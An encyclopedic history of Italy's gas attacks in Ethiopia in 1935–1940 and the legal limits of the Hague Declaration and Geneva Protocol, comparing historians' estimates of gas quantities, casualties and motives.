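# Chemical and biological attacks on opponents unable to retaliate in kind, 1935–1945

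## Chemical and biological weapons and the law by 1935

Chemical weapons injure people with poisonous substances, and biological weapons spread disease. Two states repeatedly used such weapons in war between 1935 and 1945. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas and disease agents in China. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States held stocks of gas during the same years but did not use them on one another's armies.

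Unlike the great powers, Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind, that is, answer gas with gas. In these cases, "defenseless" means unable to retaliate in this way. Lack of protection, such as gas masks, is a separate problem, though the two often go together. Cosmo Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, told the House of Lords on 30 March 1936 that the Ethiopian army had neither poison gases nor any means of protection against them (Hansard, 1936).

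### What gas does to people

The chemical agents of the period had very different effects. Irritant agents are the tear, sneezing and vomiting gases. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes their modern police versions as temporarily incapacitating people by irritating the eyes, mouth, throat, lungs and skin. Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs and can suffocate the victim. Blister agents, chiefly sulfur mustard (mustard gas) and lewisite, burn the skin, eyes and airways.

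British medical records from the First World War show that chemical agents differed widely in how many casualties they caused and what share of those casualties died. The records are reprinted in SIPRI (1971), a history of chemical and biological weapons by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. From July 1917, German mustard gas caused more than 124,000 recorded British casualties, of whom fewer than 2 percent died. Arsenic-based irritants caused roughly 18,000 casualties and no recorded deaths. Chlorine mixed with phosgene caused about 4,200 casualties, of whom 24 percent died.

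The low death rate for mustard gas can mislead, because it comes from soldiers who had masks, some training and field hospitals, and it leaves out men who died before they reached medical care. Leaving out those deaths can make a large difference. Medical posts recorded some 7,000 British casualties and 350 deaths from the first chlorine attacks, in the spring of 1915, when the men had no masks. General Foulkes, who commanded the British chemical troops, put the true figures at 10,000 and 3,000.

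Defending a single soldier against the early gases was simple in principle, as SIPRI notes, but it took drill as well as equipment. At Loos in September 1915 German soldiers already had respirators, but many still breathed the gas before they got them on. Mustard gas was harder to protect against because it also injured the skin, so full protection meant covering the body as well as wearing a mask. British army doctors who treated 67 of its first victims in July 1917 found that 53 had used their gas helmets, according to a 1920 medical paper excerpted in *Wisdom from the past*. Lang had the danger to the skin in mind when he spoke of Ethiopians walking barefoot over contaminated ground. Ethiopian villagers had few masks, boots or doctors and little warning, so they were exposed to the agent's full effects.

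### The First World War

Both sides began with irritants. French troops used police tear gas early in the war, and in October 1914 German artillery fired irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle, where the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. German troops first used lethal gas on 22 April 1915, when they released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. In early May the Allies decided to retaliate in kind, and Britain made its first gas attack at Loos that September.

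For those few months the Allies were themselves defenseless in the sense defined above. SIPRI doubts that Germany attacked because its enemies could not retaliate in kind, since chlorine was among the simplest industrial chemicals to make and Allied factories were already producing a little. The German command seems to have regarded Ypres as a trial of an experimental weapon.

The British government justified its own decision to use gas as self-defense. Lang read to the Lords the prime minister's 1915 reply to Lang's predecessor. In it, the prime minister regretted the step on humanitarian grounds but refused to deny soldiers a weapon that the enemy was already using effectively. Lang argued that Italy had no such excuse in 1936.

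By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents were using as much gas as they could make. *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, counts 1.3 million gas casualties, more than 90,000 of them fatal. Shells and bullets killed far more people. Gas caused 7.6 percent of British battle casualties in France, and about 3 percent of the men it injured died. Among all British battle casualties, at least a quarter died in every year from 1915 to 1918. Once both sides had masks, gas mostly wore armies down.

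### The Hague Declaration of 1899

A treaty against gas existed before any army had used gas on a large scale. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as the International Committee of the Red Cross titles its published text, the contracting powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases."

The promise covered only projectiles, so its wording did not cover the chlorine released from cylinders at Ypres. It applied only in a war between contracting powers, and it lapsed as soon as a power outside the treaty joined one of the belligerents.

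Read literally, that last clause meant the Declaration stopped protecting China in December 1941, when the United States entered the war on China's side. Japan had ratified the Declaration in 1900 and China in 1904, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, but the United States is not on the list.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

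After 1918 the victors forbade Germany to make or hold chemical weapons but did not bind themselves. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2026) traces how a general ban emerged. In 1920, military advisers to the new League of Nations judged that gas was cruel, though no crueller than some other methods of warfare so long as armies used it only on combatants. They called its use against civilians "barbarous and inexcusable." In 1922, under pressure from public opinion, five powers meeting in Washington signed a treaty that banned gas outright. It never came into force, because France objected to its separate rules on submarines. The protocol that states signed in Geneva on 17 June 1925 took much of its language from that treaty's condemnation of gas.

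The Geneva text extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". No army had yet used disease as a major weapon, and the scientists a League of Nations committee consulted in 1923 and 1924 doubted that it would have much military value. An epidemic would spread to civilians and across borders, and might outlast the war. The committee still warned that scientific progress could turn germs into a formidable weapon.

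The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* (1925) bans the use of gas and germ weapons but does not limit research, manufacture or stockpiling, so a state could comply fully and still prepare for gas war. The English text does not specify whether "other gases" included irritants, and lawyers were still arguing over the point decades later.

The parties also agreed to be bound only "as between themselves." Zanders reads this as a contract. On this reading, if one belligerent broke the Protocol, its victim regained the right to use the same weapons. The Protocol also did not protect an opponent outside it, whether a state that had not joined, a colony or a rebel movement.

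Many governments stated these limits in reservations, the conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. France, Britain and the Soviet Union each declared that the Protocol bound them only toward other parties, and would cease to bind them toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. The Netherlands reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons only, so it gave up germ weapons even in response to a germ attack. The texts appear in *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), published in the Dutch official treaty series, Tractatenblad.

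The Protocol did very little to protect states that had no gas. It set up no court, inspectors or penalty, and the only remedy it left a victim was to use gas in return, which these states could not do. Outside powers could punish a violator, but the Protocol did not oblige them to. In March 1937 Sir William Davison, a British member of parliament, complained that the Protocol had no sanctions behind it and asked for a treaty that did. The government's spokesman saw little prospect of agreement (Hansard, 1937).

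### Who was bound

The table gives the position of the states most relevant to the cases and the date each ratified or joined the Protocol. Its sources are the lists in Treaty Database and Tractatenblad, and the current Dutch register of parties, Verdragenbank's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*.

| State | Hague Declaration | Geneva Protocol | Reserved a right to retaliate |
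|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1900 | April 1928 | No |
| Ethiopia | August 1935 | September or October 1935 | No |
| Japan | 1900 | Signed 1925, ratified 1970 | Not a party |
| China | 1904 | August 1929 | No |
| Britain | 1907 | April 1930 | Yes |
| Germany | 1900 | April 1929 | No |
| United States | Never joined | Signed 1925, ratified 1975 | Not a party |

Italy's legal position was the clearest because it had ratified the Protocol without conditions. Viscount Cecil, who had pressed the League to address gas warfare in the 1920s, argued in the House of Lords in March 1936 that an Italian gas attack on Ethiopia would also break a treaty with Britain and every other party.

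Ethiopia had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but completed the formalities only as war approached. Tractatenblad dates its accession to 18 September 1935, and Verdragenbank to 7 October. Italy invaded between those dates, on 3 October. The dates may differ because each state notified France, which then notified the others. By either date, Ethiopia was a party before the mustard-gas attacks began in December. It had also joined the Hague Declaration in August.

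China was a party to the Geneva Protocol throughout its war with Japan, although some accounts treat it as a party only from 1952. That date comes from July 1952, when Zhou Enlai, foreign minister of the People's Republic, informed France that his government had decided to recognize the earlier Nationalist government's accession, made "in the name of China" on 7 August 1929. Verdragenbank again gives a slightly later date than Tractatenblad, 24 August 1929. The British government's list of March 1937 includes China among the full parties.

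China had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol but could not invoke it against Japan, which had signed without ratifying. Japan was bound toward China by the narrower Hague Declaration of 1899 on gas projectiles, at least until the end of 1941. The declaration dealt only with gas, so Japan had no equivalent obligation to China on disease. Most states and lawyers now regard the Protocol's ban as customary law, binding even on states that never joined, but it is much less certain that the ban was customary law in the 1930s.

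The reservations also weakened the law between the great powers. Italy had already broken the Protocol in Ethiopia when it went to war with Britain in June 1940. On a plain reading of the British reservation, Britain was free to use gas on Italian forces, but did not.

### Colonial uses before 1935

Before the gas attacks in Ethiopia, European states had already used gas on people who had none. According to the timeline in EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The History of Chemical Warfare*, Spain and France used chemical agents against Berber rebels in the Rif, in northern Morocco, between 1921 and 1927, and Italy dropped mustard bombs in Libya in 1928.

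Chemical weapons use is better documented for Morocco than for Libya. SIPRI's 1971 catalog of known and alleged uses has an entry for Morocco, and DIIS counts Spain as the eighth state to possess chemical weapons, from the 1920s, which shows that Spain had the weapons but not that it used them. The timeline mentions Libya in a single line, with no place or document, and the accompanying narrative goes straight from the Rif to Ethiopia. SIPRI's catalog has no heading for Libya.

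Neither campaign clearly broke the Protocol. It came into force only in February 1928, Spain did not ratify it until August 1929, and in any case neither the Rif rebels nor the Libyans were parties to it.

### Two explanations of restraint

The law left too much open to fully explain why the great powers showed restraint toward one another. There are two other main possible explanations.

One reason a government may hold back from using gas is fear that the enemy will retaliate with gas against its soldiers and cities. The British army reasoned this way as early as the winter of 1914, when chemists in London offered it an irritant for clearing dugouts. Officials thought the substance too mild to breach the Hague rules, but rejected it for fear of leading the Germans to use it too.

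The other explanation is a norm, a shared standard that makes an act seem wrong or unfitting whatever the penalty. On this account, governments and officers held back because they thought decent armies did not use gas. That feeling also predates Ypres. SIPRI describes toxic weapons in 1914 as obnoxious to the professional code of soldiers. The drafters at Geneva appealed to the same feeling when they wrote of a ban "binding alike the conscience and the practice of nations."

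Fear of reprisal and a norm against gas would each lead two powers that both have it to refrain from using it, so their restraint does not show which was the cause. The two explanations lead to different behavior when only one side has gas. Fear of reprisal gives an attacker no reason to spare an opponent who cannot retaliate in kind, while a norm that covers everyone would protect that opponent too.

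## Italy's gas attacks in the Ethiopian war, 1935–1936

Ethiopia had kept its independence while European powers took over most of Africa, and in 1896 its army had beaten an Italian army at Adwa. On 3 October 1935 Benito Mussolini, the Fascist dictator of Italy, sent a far larger force to conquer Ethiopia. The main army invaded from Eritrea, the Italian colony to the north, and a smaller one from Italian Somalia in the south.

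Estimates of the two sides' numbers differ widely. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, give about 110,000 Italian soldiers and roughly 800,000 Ethiopians. Mattioli (2003), in *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt*, a study of the gas war, counts about 520,000 men on the Italian side by May 1936, including colonial troops and 100,000 laborers. He cites an estimate of 250,000 Ethiopians. Mussolini kept sending reinforcements, which may explain part of the gap.

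Italy was much better armed than Ethiopia. It had tanks, flamethrowers, modern artillery and about 300 aircraft at the start of the war. Ethiopia had some machine guns, a few anti-aircraft batteries and almost no air force. Most of its soldiers carried traditional weapons, especially spears. Its best unit, Emperor Haile Selassie's Imperial Guard, had about 15,000 men.

### Preparations before the invasion

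An Italian plan for invading Ethiopia already included gas in 1926, according to *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023), a study of the attacks and the diplomacy around them. Italian commanders then gained experience with mustard gas in Libya. The record of that campaign is thin, but Mattioli lists attacks on Gifa on 6 January 1928, a tent camp that February, and the oasis of Taizerbo in 1930. Marshal Pietro Badoglio, who ordered the Taizerbo attack as governor of Libya, commanded the invasion of Ethiopia five years later.

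In November 1932 Emilio De Bono, the minister for the colonies, argued for massive air attacks that would spread panic among Ethiopian troops who had no protection against gas. On 30 December 1934 Mussolini set out his decision for war in a memorandum to Badoglio, by then chief of the general staff, and asked for absolute superiority in artillery and gas. In May 1935 the chiefs of staff agreed to use the air force as a weapon of terror and confirmed that they would use gas.

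Mattioli lists five conditions that made it easier for Italy to choose gas. Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind, Italy's leaders were willing to fight without limits, outside powers were indifferent, pilots killed from a distance, and the invaders were racist. The military case in the planning papers he quotes is different. De Bono wrote about the Ethiopians' lack of protection, and Badoglio about their lack of any adequate answer to Italian air power. The planners did not weigh the risk of an Ethiopian gas attack in these papers, perhaps because they saw none.

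The Italian air force developed a mustard-gas bomb, the C.500.T, for East Africa, ordered 4,600 of them and shipped 3,300 there. The Italians built gas-bomb depots near Asmara in Eritrea and Mogadishu in Somalia, opened a chemical-service office at Asmara in July 1935, and stocked 100,000 gas masks. Ethiopia ordered 3,000 masks from Japan, but they reached the port of Djibouti after the war was over.

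In May 1935 Italy's ambassador in Paris complained to the French foreign minister that six ships had delivered gas to Djibouti for the Ethiopians. Carnevale calls the story false. Italian pressure nevertheless stopped French arms from reaching Ethiopia, although a 1930 treaty allowed France to send them.

### Reports of gas before any gas

Newspapers reported Italian gas attacks more than two months before the attacks began. In September 1935 Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, proposed spreading news of gas bombing as soon as war broke out, whether or not it had happened, to deter Italy from using gas. The news agency United Press carried such a report on 9 October, and *The Times* followed on 15 October. Carnevale treats both as false. SIPRI also doubted a report from the same month that Italy had used chlorine in the Ogaden, in the south.

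Mussolini had not yet decided whether to allow gas when those reports appeared. General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded the southern front, had asked for permission to use it on 8 September, nearly a month before the invasion. Mussolini granted permission on 27 October and renewed it on 16 December. Graziani did not use gas until the war in the north began to go badly.

### The Christmas offensive and the first attacks

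De Bono, the first Italian commander, reached the town of Makale in about forty days and then paused to secure his supply lines. Mussolini wanted quick victories and replaced him in November with Badoglio, who also ended up on the defensive. The Ethiopians attacked in mid-December. Ras Imru (*ras* is a high Ethiopian title) led 40,000 men back through the province of Tigray toward Eritrea and forced an Italian division to retreat 60 kilometers. Badoglio called for more divisions and considered positioning his whole force on the Eritrean border.

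On 22 December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Imru's men as they prepared to cross the Takkaze River. In an interview thirty years later with Angelo Del Boca, an Italian journalist and historian, Imru described an attack on the morning of 23 December. He said the planes dropped strange barrels that broke open on the ground or in the river and released a colorless liquid. Several hundred of his men screamed in pain as blisters covered their bare feet, hands and faces. Others, who had drunk from the river, took hours to die. Farmers watering their herds and people from nearby villages were among the victims. Imru said he did not know what to tell his officers when they asked him what to do.

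Mustard gas usually takes some hours to raise blisters, so Imru may have remembered the events of the day as closer together than they were. The date and place he gave closely match the other evidence. On 24 December three of Graziani's bombers made the first gas attack in the south, at Areri, where they also hit herds of cattle and camels.

Mattioli and Carnevale both explain the first attack as a response to the Ethiopian offensive, and the American chargé d'affaires in Addis Ababa drew the same conclusion at the time. SIPRI thought in 1971 that the attack was probably experimental, because the orders and battle plans in Badoglio's memoirs suggest that his troops could have coped without gas. The memoirs are weak evidence for this, because Badoglio published them in 1936 under a regime that had forbidden newspapers to report the gas attacks, and he had good reason to present himself as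 in control. But Carnevale also finds that the front was never close to collapse. Badoglio faced an embarrassing setback when he turned to gas, and Mussolini wanted the offensive stopped before the Italian public grew uneasy.

Historians disagree about who gave the final order. Mussolini's telegram allowing Badoglio to use any gas, even on a vast scale, is dated 28 December, so Carnevale concludes that Badoglio acted before he had permission. Mattioli describes a joint decision by Mussolini and the high command. In either case, Mussolini approved within a week of the first attack.

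In early January, as Ethiopia protested abroad, Mussolini asked his commanders to hold back on using gas. He allowed it again on 9 January, and Graziani used 1.7 tonnes in the battle of Ganale Doria between 12 and 15 January. Mattioli finds that the air force stopped dropping gas for a few days whenever foreign protests grew especially loud, and resumed once they had died down. These pauses made little difference to the total. On the northern front, the air force dropped 370 of the large C.500.T bombs in January and 423 in February.

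### From Amba Aradam to Lake Ashangi

The two armies fought in the Tembien region, west of Makale, from 20 to 24 January. The Ethiopian commander there, Ras Kassa, later said that gas had forced his men back at Warieu Pass. On 10 February Badoglio attacked Amba Aradam, a mountain stronghold near Makale. The Italians bombed it with mustard gas and, in three days, fired 1,367 shells filled with an arsenic compound. Mattioli knows of no other use of gas artillery in the war.

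Carnevale writes that aircraft dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas on Amba Aradam, the largest quantity used against one target in the war. Mattioli counts 423 C.500.T bombs dropped on the entire northern front in February. Each held 212 kilograms of mustard gas, so together they would have held about 90 tonnes, which is hard to reconcile with Carnevale's figure.

Badoglio then defeated the other northern armies, in Tembien at the end of February and in Shire at the beginning of March. Haile Selassie attacked him at Maychew on 31 March and had lost by evening. In the first week of April the Italians destroyed what remained of the emperor's army as it retreated toward Lake Ashangi.

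Grip and Hart report gas attacks at Shire and Maychew and on the survivors around the lake. Carnevale says the Italians used no gas in the final pursuit because their own leading troops were too close to the fleeing Ethiopians. The Ethiopian government's list of attacked places, reprinted by Grip and Hart, includes Korem, a town near the lake, on 4 to 7 April. Reports gathered by SIPRI also describe four days of attacks on Korem that week, with many civilian casualties. Carnevale's account and the reports of gas at Korem could both be right if aircraft gassed the town but not the battlefield. Mattioli's count of large bombs in the north ends on 29 March, so it cannot settle the question.

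Reports of gas attacks in the south continued into the second week of April. Badoglio entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936 and Mussolini declared the war over, but Italian aircraft kept dropping gas on the resistance for years.

Italy held some weapons back even though Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. Early plans had considered spreading cholera, typhus and dysentery. According to Carnevale, Mussolini authorized Badoglio to use bacteriological weapons around the time of Amba Aradam, but Badoglio refused because nobody could predict the consequences. Mattioli instead credits Mussolini, who judged that germ warfare would do more political harm than military good and would endanger Italian soldiers. The air force also attacked the large towns with explosives and incendiaries instead of gas, and Mussolini spared Addis Ababa from terror raids because foreigners lived there. The reasons in these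 accounts are political harm and danger to Italy's own side, and neither historian mentions fear of Ethiopian retaliation.

### What gas did for the Italian campaign

Ethiopia's highlands are steep and broken, so an army crossing them had to use a limited number of fords, passes and valleys. Italian aircraft closed these routes with mustard gas, which stays dangerous on the ground for days. This forced Ethiopian units into long detours or trapped them where they were. Gas on either side of an advancing Italian column also made an ambush less likely. SIPRI points out that the Italians then had less need to post men on the heights, and that the Ethiopians lost some of the advantage of their experience in mountain warfare.

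The Italians also tried to disrupt Ethiopian movement behind the front. SIPRI interprets the repeated attacks on Korem this way because the town was a communications hub in the north. After the Ethiopians lost a battle, Italian aircraft attacked the retreating men with gas, explosives and machine guns to keep the army from regrouping.

Mattioli writes that Italian commanders also used gas against civilians. Commanders, notably Graziani in the south, had rivers, watering places and herds contaminated to spread terror and destroy people's means of living. Ethiopian soldiers who avoided the gas might still have nothing safe to drink on the march.

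SIPRI argues that mustard gas acts too slowly to stop advancing troops, while Mattioli says that it stopped the Christmas offensive. They disagree partly over what "stop" means. A man with mustard gas on his skin can go on fighting for some hours, but an army whose river crossing is poisoned cannot easily bring up the rest of its men. Imru's troops had also never seen such a weapon. But one northern commander reported that his army soon got used to the bombs, and Haile Selassie said that his soldiers learned to scatter.

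### Why soldiers and villagers were so exposed

Most Ethiopian soldiers were barefoot, had no masks, and wore light clothing that left much of their skin uncovered. The few masks the government had hurriedly bought for the Imperial Guard protected poorly against mustard gas, which ate through the rubber. After the first attacks, Haile Selassie sent a German publication on gas defense to the front, but Carnevale doubts it helped much.

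Villagers had no shelters and did not know what gas was or how long it lasted. They had to keep using the same streams and pastures. Most people who might have objected to the attacks did not see them. Italian aircraft dropped gas well away from Italian troops for safety, so few Italian soldiers saw what it did, and many veterans later had no memory of it.

Scholars still disagree about whether the Italians also sprayed gas over whole districts. Haile Selassie told the League of Nations in June 1936 that from late January groups of up to eighteen aircraft had sprayed people, cattle, lakes and pastures with deadly gas. SIPRI accepted this and thought that spraying had largely replaced bombs. Mattioli calls the spray planes a persistent legend. He notes that even historians very critical of Italy now reject it, and that Del Boca, who once believed it, changed his mind. Italian preparations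 support Mattioli's view. The air force tested spraying equipment in January 1935 but gave it up two months later in favor of the C.500.T bomb, which scattered its contents as fine droplets that people below could easily have mistaken for spray.

Italy chose to poison water and livestock, and its aircraft sometimes bombed small settlements with gas, though if Mattioli is right, it did not try to gas the countryside at random. John Melly, who led the British Red Cross unit, wrote in April 1936 that his staff had treated hundreds of gas victims, including infants in their mothers' arms.

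### How much gas Italy used

The estimates measure different things, and the people who made them had different access to the records. Grip and Hart cite a US Military Intelligence bulletin of July 1941, which drew on information from the British War Office. Carnevale cites a secret 1953 report by the Italian air staff. Mattioli gives his own estimate and also quotes the historian Alberto Sbacchi, and SIPRI reports a Soviet estimate.

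| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Military Intelligence, 1941 | Bombs used | 4,336 mustard-gas bombs and 540 filled with an arsenic irritant |
| Italian air staff, 1953 | Bombs used | 1,020 C.500.T in the north; 267 small mustard-gas and 271 phosgene bombs in the south |
| Mattioli | Gas used | About 300 tonnes |
| Sbacchi | Mustard gas dropped by aircraft | 317 tonnes, in about 1,600 C.500.T |
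| Carnevale | Gas used | At least 350 tonnes |
| Soviet authors | Gas brought into Ethiopia | About 700 tons, 60 percent of it blister agents |

The American count of mustard-gas bombs is more than three times the Italian count. Only 3,300 C.500.T bombs reached East Africa, so the American count, if correct, must also include a great many small bombs. The Italian count is probably too low. It includes no large bombs in the south, where Mattioli finds at least 128, and he advises caution with figures from Italian military archives.

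Adding those 128 to the northern total gives about 240 tonnes of mustard gas in the large bombs alone. The estimates of 300 to 350 tonnes are therefore plausible, but they rest on more than the surviving bomb counts. The Soviet figure is for gas brought into the country, so it does not contradict them. The 3,300 large bombs that Italy shipped would have held about 700 tonnes, although all of that would have been mustard gas.

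### How many people it injured and killed

The most precise casualty figure comes from a Soviet book of 1962, which attributes 15,000 of about 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties to chemical weapons. It is hard to check because neither SIPRI nor Grip and Hart, who both repeat it, explains how it was calculated. The figure covers only soldiers and includes the wounded as well as the dead. The total of 50,000 looks low beside the Ethiopian government's claim in 1946 that 275,000 soldiers and civilians had died between October 1935 and May 1936. If the true total was higher, gas may have caused a smaller share of army casualties than the nearly one-third that the Soviet figures imply.

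Haile Selassie gave a higher number in his speech to the League. Grip and Hart understood him to say that mustard gas had killed tens of thousands of people. In Mattioli's German version, he speaks of tens of thousands of victims, which could include the injured. Mattioli considers the speech largely accurate, with some exaggeration. The emperor was making a last appeal for help, and no one had been able to keep a count.

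Mattioli estimates that gas bombing had killed several thousand Ethiopians by the end of April 1936 and blinded or maimed many more. His estimate relies on a written communication from Del Boca, so it is a specialist's judgment rather than a count of deaths. Individual recollections can suggest a much higher toll. An Italian laborer remembered thousands of dead along a single stream, which would come close to Mattioli's total for the whole war.

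Foreign medical teams recorded what they saw at the time. By March 1936, several ambulance units near the northern front were each treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. Only a small share of the people exposed reached a foreign doctor, and survivors were the most likely to do so.

The best-supported estimate is several thousand deaths. If it is right, the gas must have killed a much larger share of its victims in Ethiopia, who had no masks, boots or hospitals, than in France. Under 2 percent of British gas casualties died in 1917 and 1918. At that rate, 3,000 deaths would mean more than 150,000 injured, a higher number than any of these sources suggests. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

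### Did gas decide the war?

Several earlier writers thought that Mussolini, under pressure from sanctions, had to win before the summer rains made fighting impossible, and that gas broke Ethiopian resistance in time. One estimated that gas shortened the war by at least nine months. In January 1936 the British Foreign Office did not expect Italy to win before the end of the dry season unless Haile Selassie died or Italy used gas on a massive scale. Italy did use gas on that scale, and it won by early May.

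SIPRI accepts that gas probably shortened the war but not that it changed the result. Italy would probably have reached Addis Ababa sooner or later unless outside powers had done much more to stop it. SIPRI also notes that the Italians found new uses for gas gradually, as they met unexpectedly stiff resistance, which does not fit the idea of a sudden gamble to beat the rains. Mattioli and Carnevale, writing decades later with much better access to the archives, also conclude that gas was not decisive. Grip and Hart give it more weight, saying it helped turn the fighting in Italy's favor.

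Gas probably did not decide the war, because Italy controlled the air, had far more artillery and machine guns, and by Mattioli's figures had more men. But a longer war would have given Ethiopia more time to find arms and allies, so a weapon that saved Italy several months was still valuable.

### Italy's claim of reprisal

Italy at first denied using gas. When denial became difficult, its government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful response to an enemy's unlawful acts. On 7 April 1936 Mussolini asked his delegate at the League, Pompeo Aloisi, to present the attacks as a response to Ethiopian atrocities and to say that the gas only put men out of action for a few hours, which would have been a fair description of tear gas but was false for mustard gas. On 20 April Aloisi told the League Council that no convention ruled out gas as a reprisal.

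Some of the alleged Ethiopian atrocities were real. Soldiers mutilated prisoners and paraded the severed head of Tito Minniti, an Italian airman who had come down in the Ogaden. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, did not deny such acts, but he distinguished atrocities by undisciplined troops from the act of a government.

The charge about bullets was much weaker. Italy accused Britain of supplying Ethiopia with dumdum bullets, which expand in the body and which a Hague agreement of 1899 had banned. Britain replied that it had sold none to Ethiopia for more than twenty years, apart from about a thousand exported in 1934 for hunting lions. In the spring of 1936 Italian diplomats prepared a dossier with documents and photographs of British-made dumdums. Carnevale recounts that a fixer close to the Italian embassy in London had fabricated the evidence. Aloisi never presented the dossier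 to the Council.

Even if every accusation had been true, the dates would count against the reprisal claim. Baudendistel (1998), in *Force versus law*, quotes the reasons that Mussolini gave his generals in secret:

| Date | Event | Reason Mussolini gave |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1935 | Mussolini authorizes gas | A last resort to overcome enemy resistance |
| 16 December 1935 | Mussolini authorizes gas again | Supreme reasons of defense |
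| 22–24 December 1935 | First mustard-gas attacks in north and south | |
| 28 December 1935 | Mussolini authorizes gas on a vast scale | The enemy's methods of war |
| 9 January 1936 | Mussolini authorizes gas again | Necessity |

Mussolini did not cite the Ethiopians' conduct as a reason for using gas until 28 December 1935, after the gas attacks had begun and almost a year after he had asked for superiority in gas. By 9 January 1936 he was again giving only a military reason. Baudendistel calls the claim that the attacks were reprisals "a pure lie."

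Italy was citing dumdum bullets as grounds for reprisal before its first gas attack, which makes this part of the chronology less damaging to it. Its diplomats complained about the bullets in the first half of December, and on 7 December a senior official, Fulvio Suvich, described the bombing of Dessie, where a hospital had been hit, as partly a reprisal for them. But Suvich was defending ordinary bombs, and Mussolini did not give this reason when he authorized gas on 16 December. On 24 December Ethiopia's foreign minister, Heruy, rejected the dumdum charge in a telegram to the League and predicted that Italy would use it to excuse its own violations.

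Italy's secrecy also counts against the claim that the attacks were reprisals. A reprisal can change an enemy's behavior only if the enemy knows what it is for. Italy announced no reprisal when the attacks began and kept news of them out of its own press.

Italy's legal argument was also weak. In letters, Italy accused Ethiopia of breaking the Geneva Protocol by using dumdum bullets, which the Protocol does not cover. Even a reservation like Britain's or France's would not have helped Italy, since Ethiopia had used neither gas nor germs.

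### The claim that Ethiopia was not a civilized nation

Italy also maintained that Ethiopia was not a civilized nation, and described the invasion as a civilizing mission. It emphasized Ethiopian slavery, and in 1935 it sent the League a long illustrated memorandum on conditions in the country. It later used photographs of mutilated Italians to make the same case. In February 1936, while his air force was bombing Ethiopians with mustard gas, Mussolini sent some of these photographs to the British and French foreign ministers and asked them to help end a ferocity that he said dishonored all humanity.

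Mattioli thinks the decision to use gas was easier because the invaders felt no need to show consideration for people they called savages and barbarians. If the norm against gas protected only civilized peoples, that description would have put Ethiopians outside it. He points out that after 1918 chemical warfare struck only peoples outside Europe. That pattern fits a norm that protected only civilized peoples, but it fits fear of reprisal equally well, since the victims he has in mind also could not retaliate in kind.

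Italy's own treaties contradicted the claim that Ethiopia was too uncivilized for the ban on gas to apply. In 1928 Italy had promised Ethiopia peace and lasting friendship, and both countries belonged to the League of Nations on equal terms. The Geneva Protocol made no exception for nations that another party considered uncivilized, and Carnevale records no Italian attempt at Geneva to argue that it did. Mussolini's government denied the attacks and then defended them as reprisals, so it evidently did not expect other governments to accept the use of gas merely because the victims were African.

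## Gas against Ethiopian resistance under occupation, 1936–1940

On 9 May 1936, four days after Badoglio entered Addis Ababa, Mussolini proclaimed an Italian empire in Ethiopia. His troops held little more than the main towns. Dominioni estimates in the 2006 article *Etiopia 11 aprile 1939 La strage segreta di Zeret* that Italians had not yet explored three-quarters of the country. At least 100,000 of Haile Selassie's soldiers remained under arms, according to the bookseller Libreria Coletti's description of a history by Del Boca. The resistance fighters, called Arbegnoch or Patriots, fought on until they and British-led forces defeated the Italians in 1941.

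On 5 June 1936 Mussolini ordered Graziani, by then viceroy of Ethiopia, to have all captured rebels shot. On 8 June, within a month of the start of this new war, he told Graziani to use gas to finish off the rebels. A month later he authorized a systematic policy of "terror and extermination" against rebels and any population that helped them. His telegrams to Graziani appear in Rochat's *L'attentato a Graziani e la repressione italiana in Etiopia nel 1936-37* (1975).

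Graziani had at first wanted to govern through Ethiopian nobles. In July he warned Rome that Italy must either keep strong forces everywhere or give the chiefs some share of power. Mussolini chose force, and on 10 September the colonial minister, Alessandro Lessona, again authorized Graziani to use gas if he thought it useful.

Two days later the air force gassed Lasta, a northern district whose lord, Wondossen Kassa, had seemed willing to accept Italian rule but would not go to Addis Ababa to submit. After armed men attacked a battalion that Graziani had sent to Wondossen's capital, Lalibela, Graziani responded with what the Italian documents call a reprisal, using asphyxiating gas "without distinction between submitted and unsubmitted" people. A mustard-gas bomb hit Wondossen's residence after he had left. Aircraft then bombed the area for days with mustard gas, incendiaries and small explosive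 bombs, and colonial troops destroyed the surrounding villages.

Graziani was punishing villagers, including some who had submitted, for an attack on soldiers, so this was not a reprisal in the legal sense. Italian troops caught and shot Wondossen in December. Lasta stayed quiet until August 1937, when its revolt began a general uprising across northern Ethiopia.

### Why some accounts stop in April 1936

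Grip and Hart date the last reported Italian gas attack to April 1936. That date is based on a list of attacked towns in a letter the Ethiopian government sent to the League of Nations on 13 April, which could not have included later attacks. *Mustard Gas Massacres and Atrocities Committed by Italy in 1939* (Endaylalu, 2018) reprints the list and identifies the letter as its source. In its file for the United Nations War Crimes Commission (UNWCC, 2023), Ethiopia also gave a list that ends in April, but described it as far from complete.

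After May 1936 there were fewer people to report a gas attack. The Ethiopian Red Cross officially ceased to exist on 3 June, and the international Red Cross papers consulted for *Force versus law* do not mention gas after 5 May. Italian censors hid the fighting. The government called its campaigns "great colonial police operations," and Rochat thinks this name was meant to preserve the image of peace in Fascist propaganda. The military archives opened only in the 1990s, and the defense ministry did not admit until 1996 that Italy had used gas.

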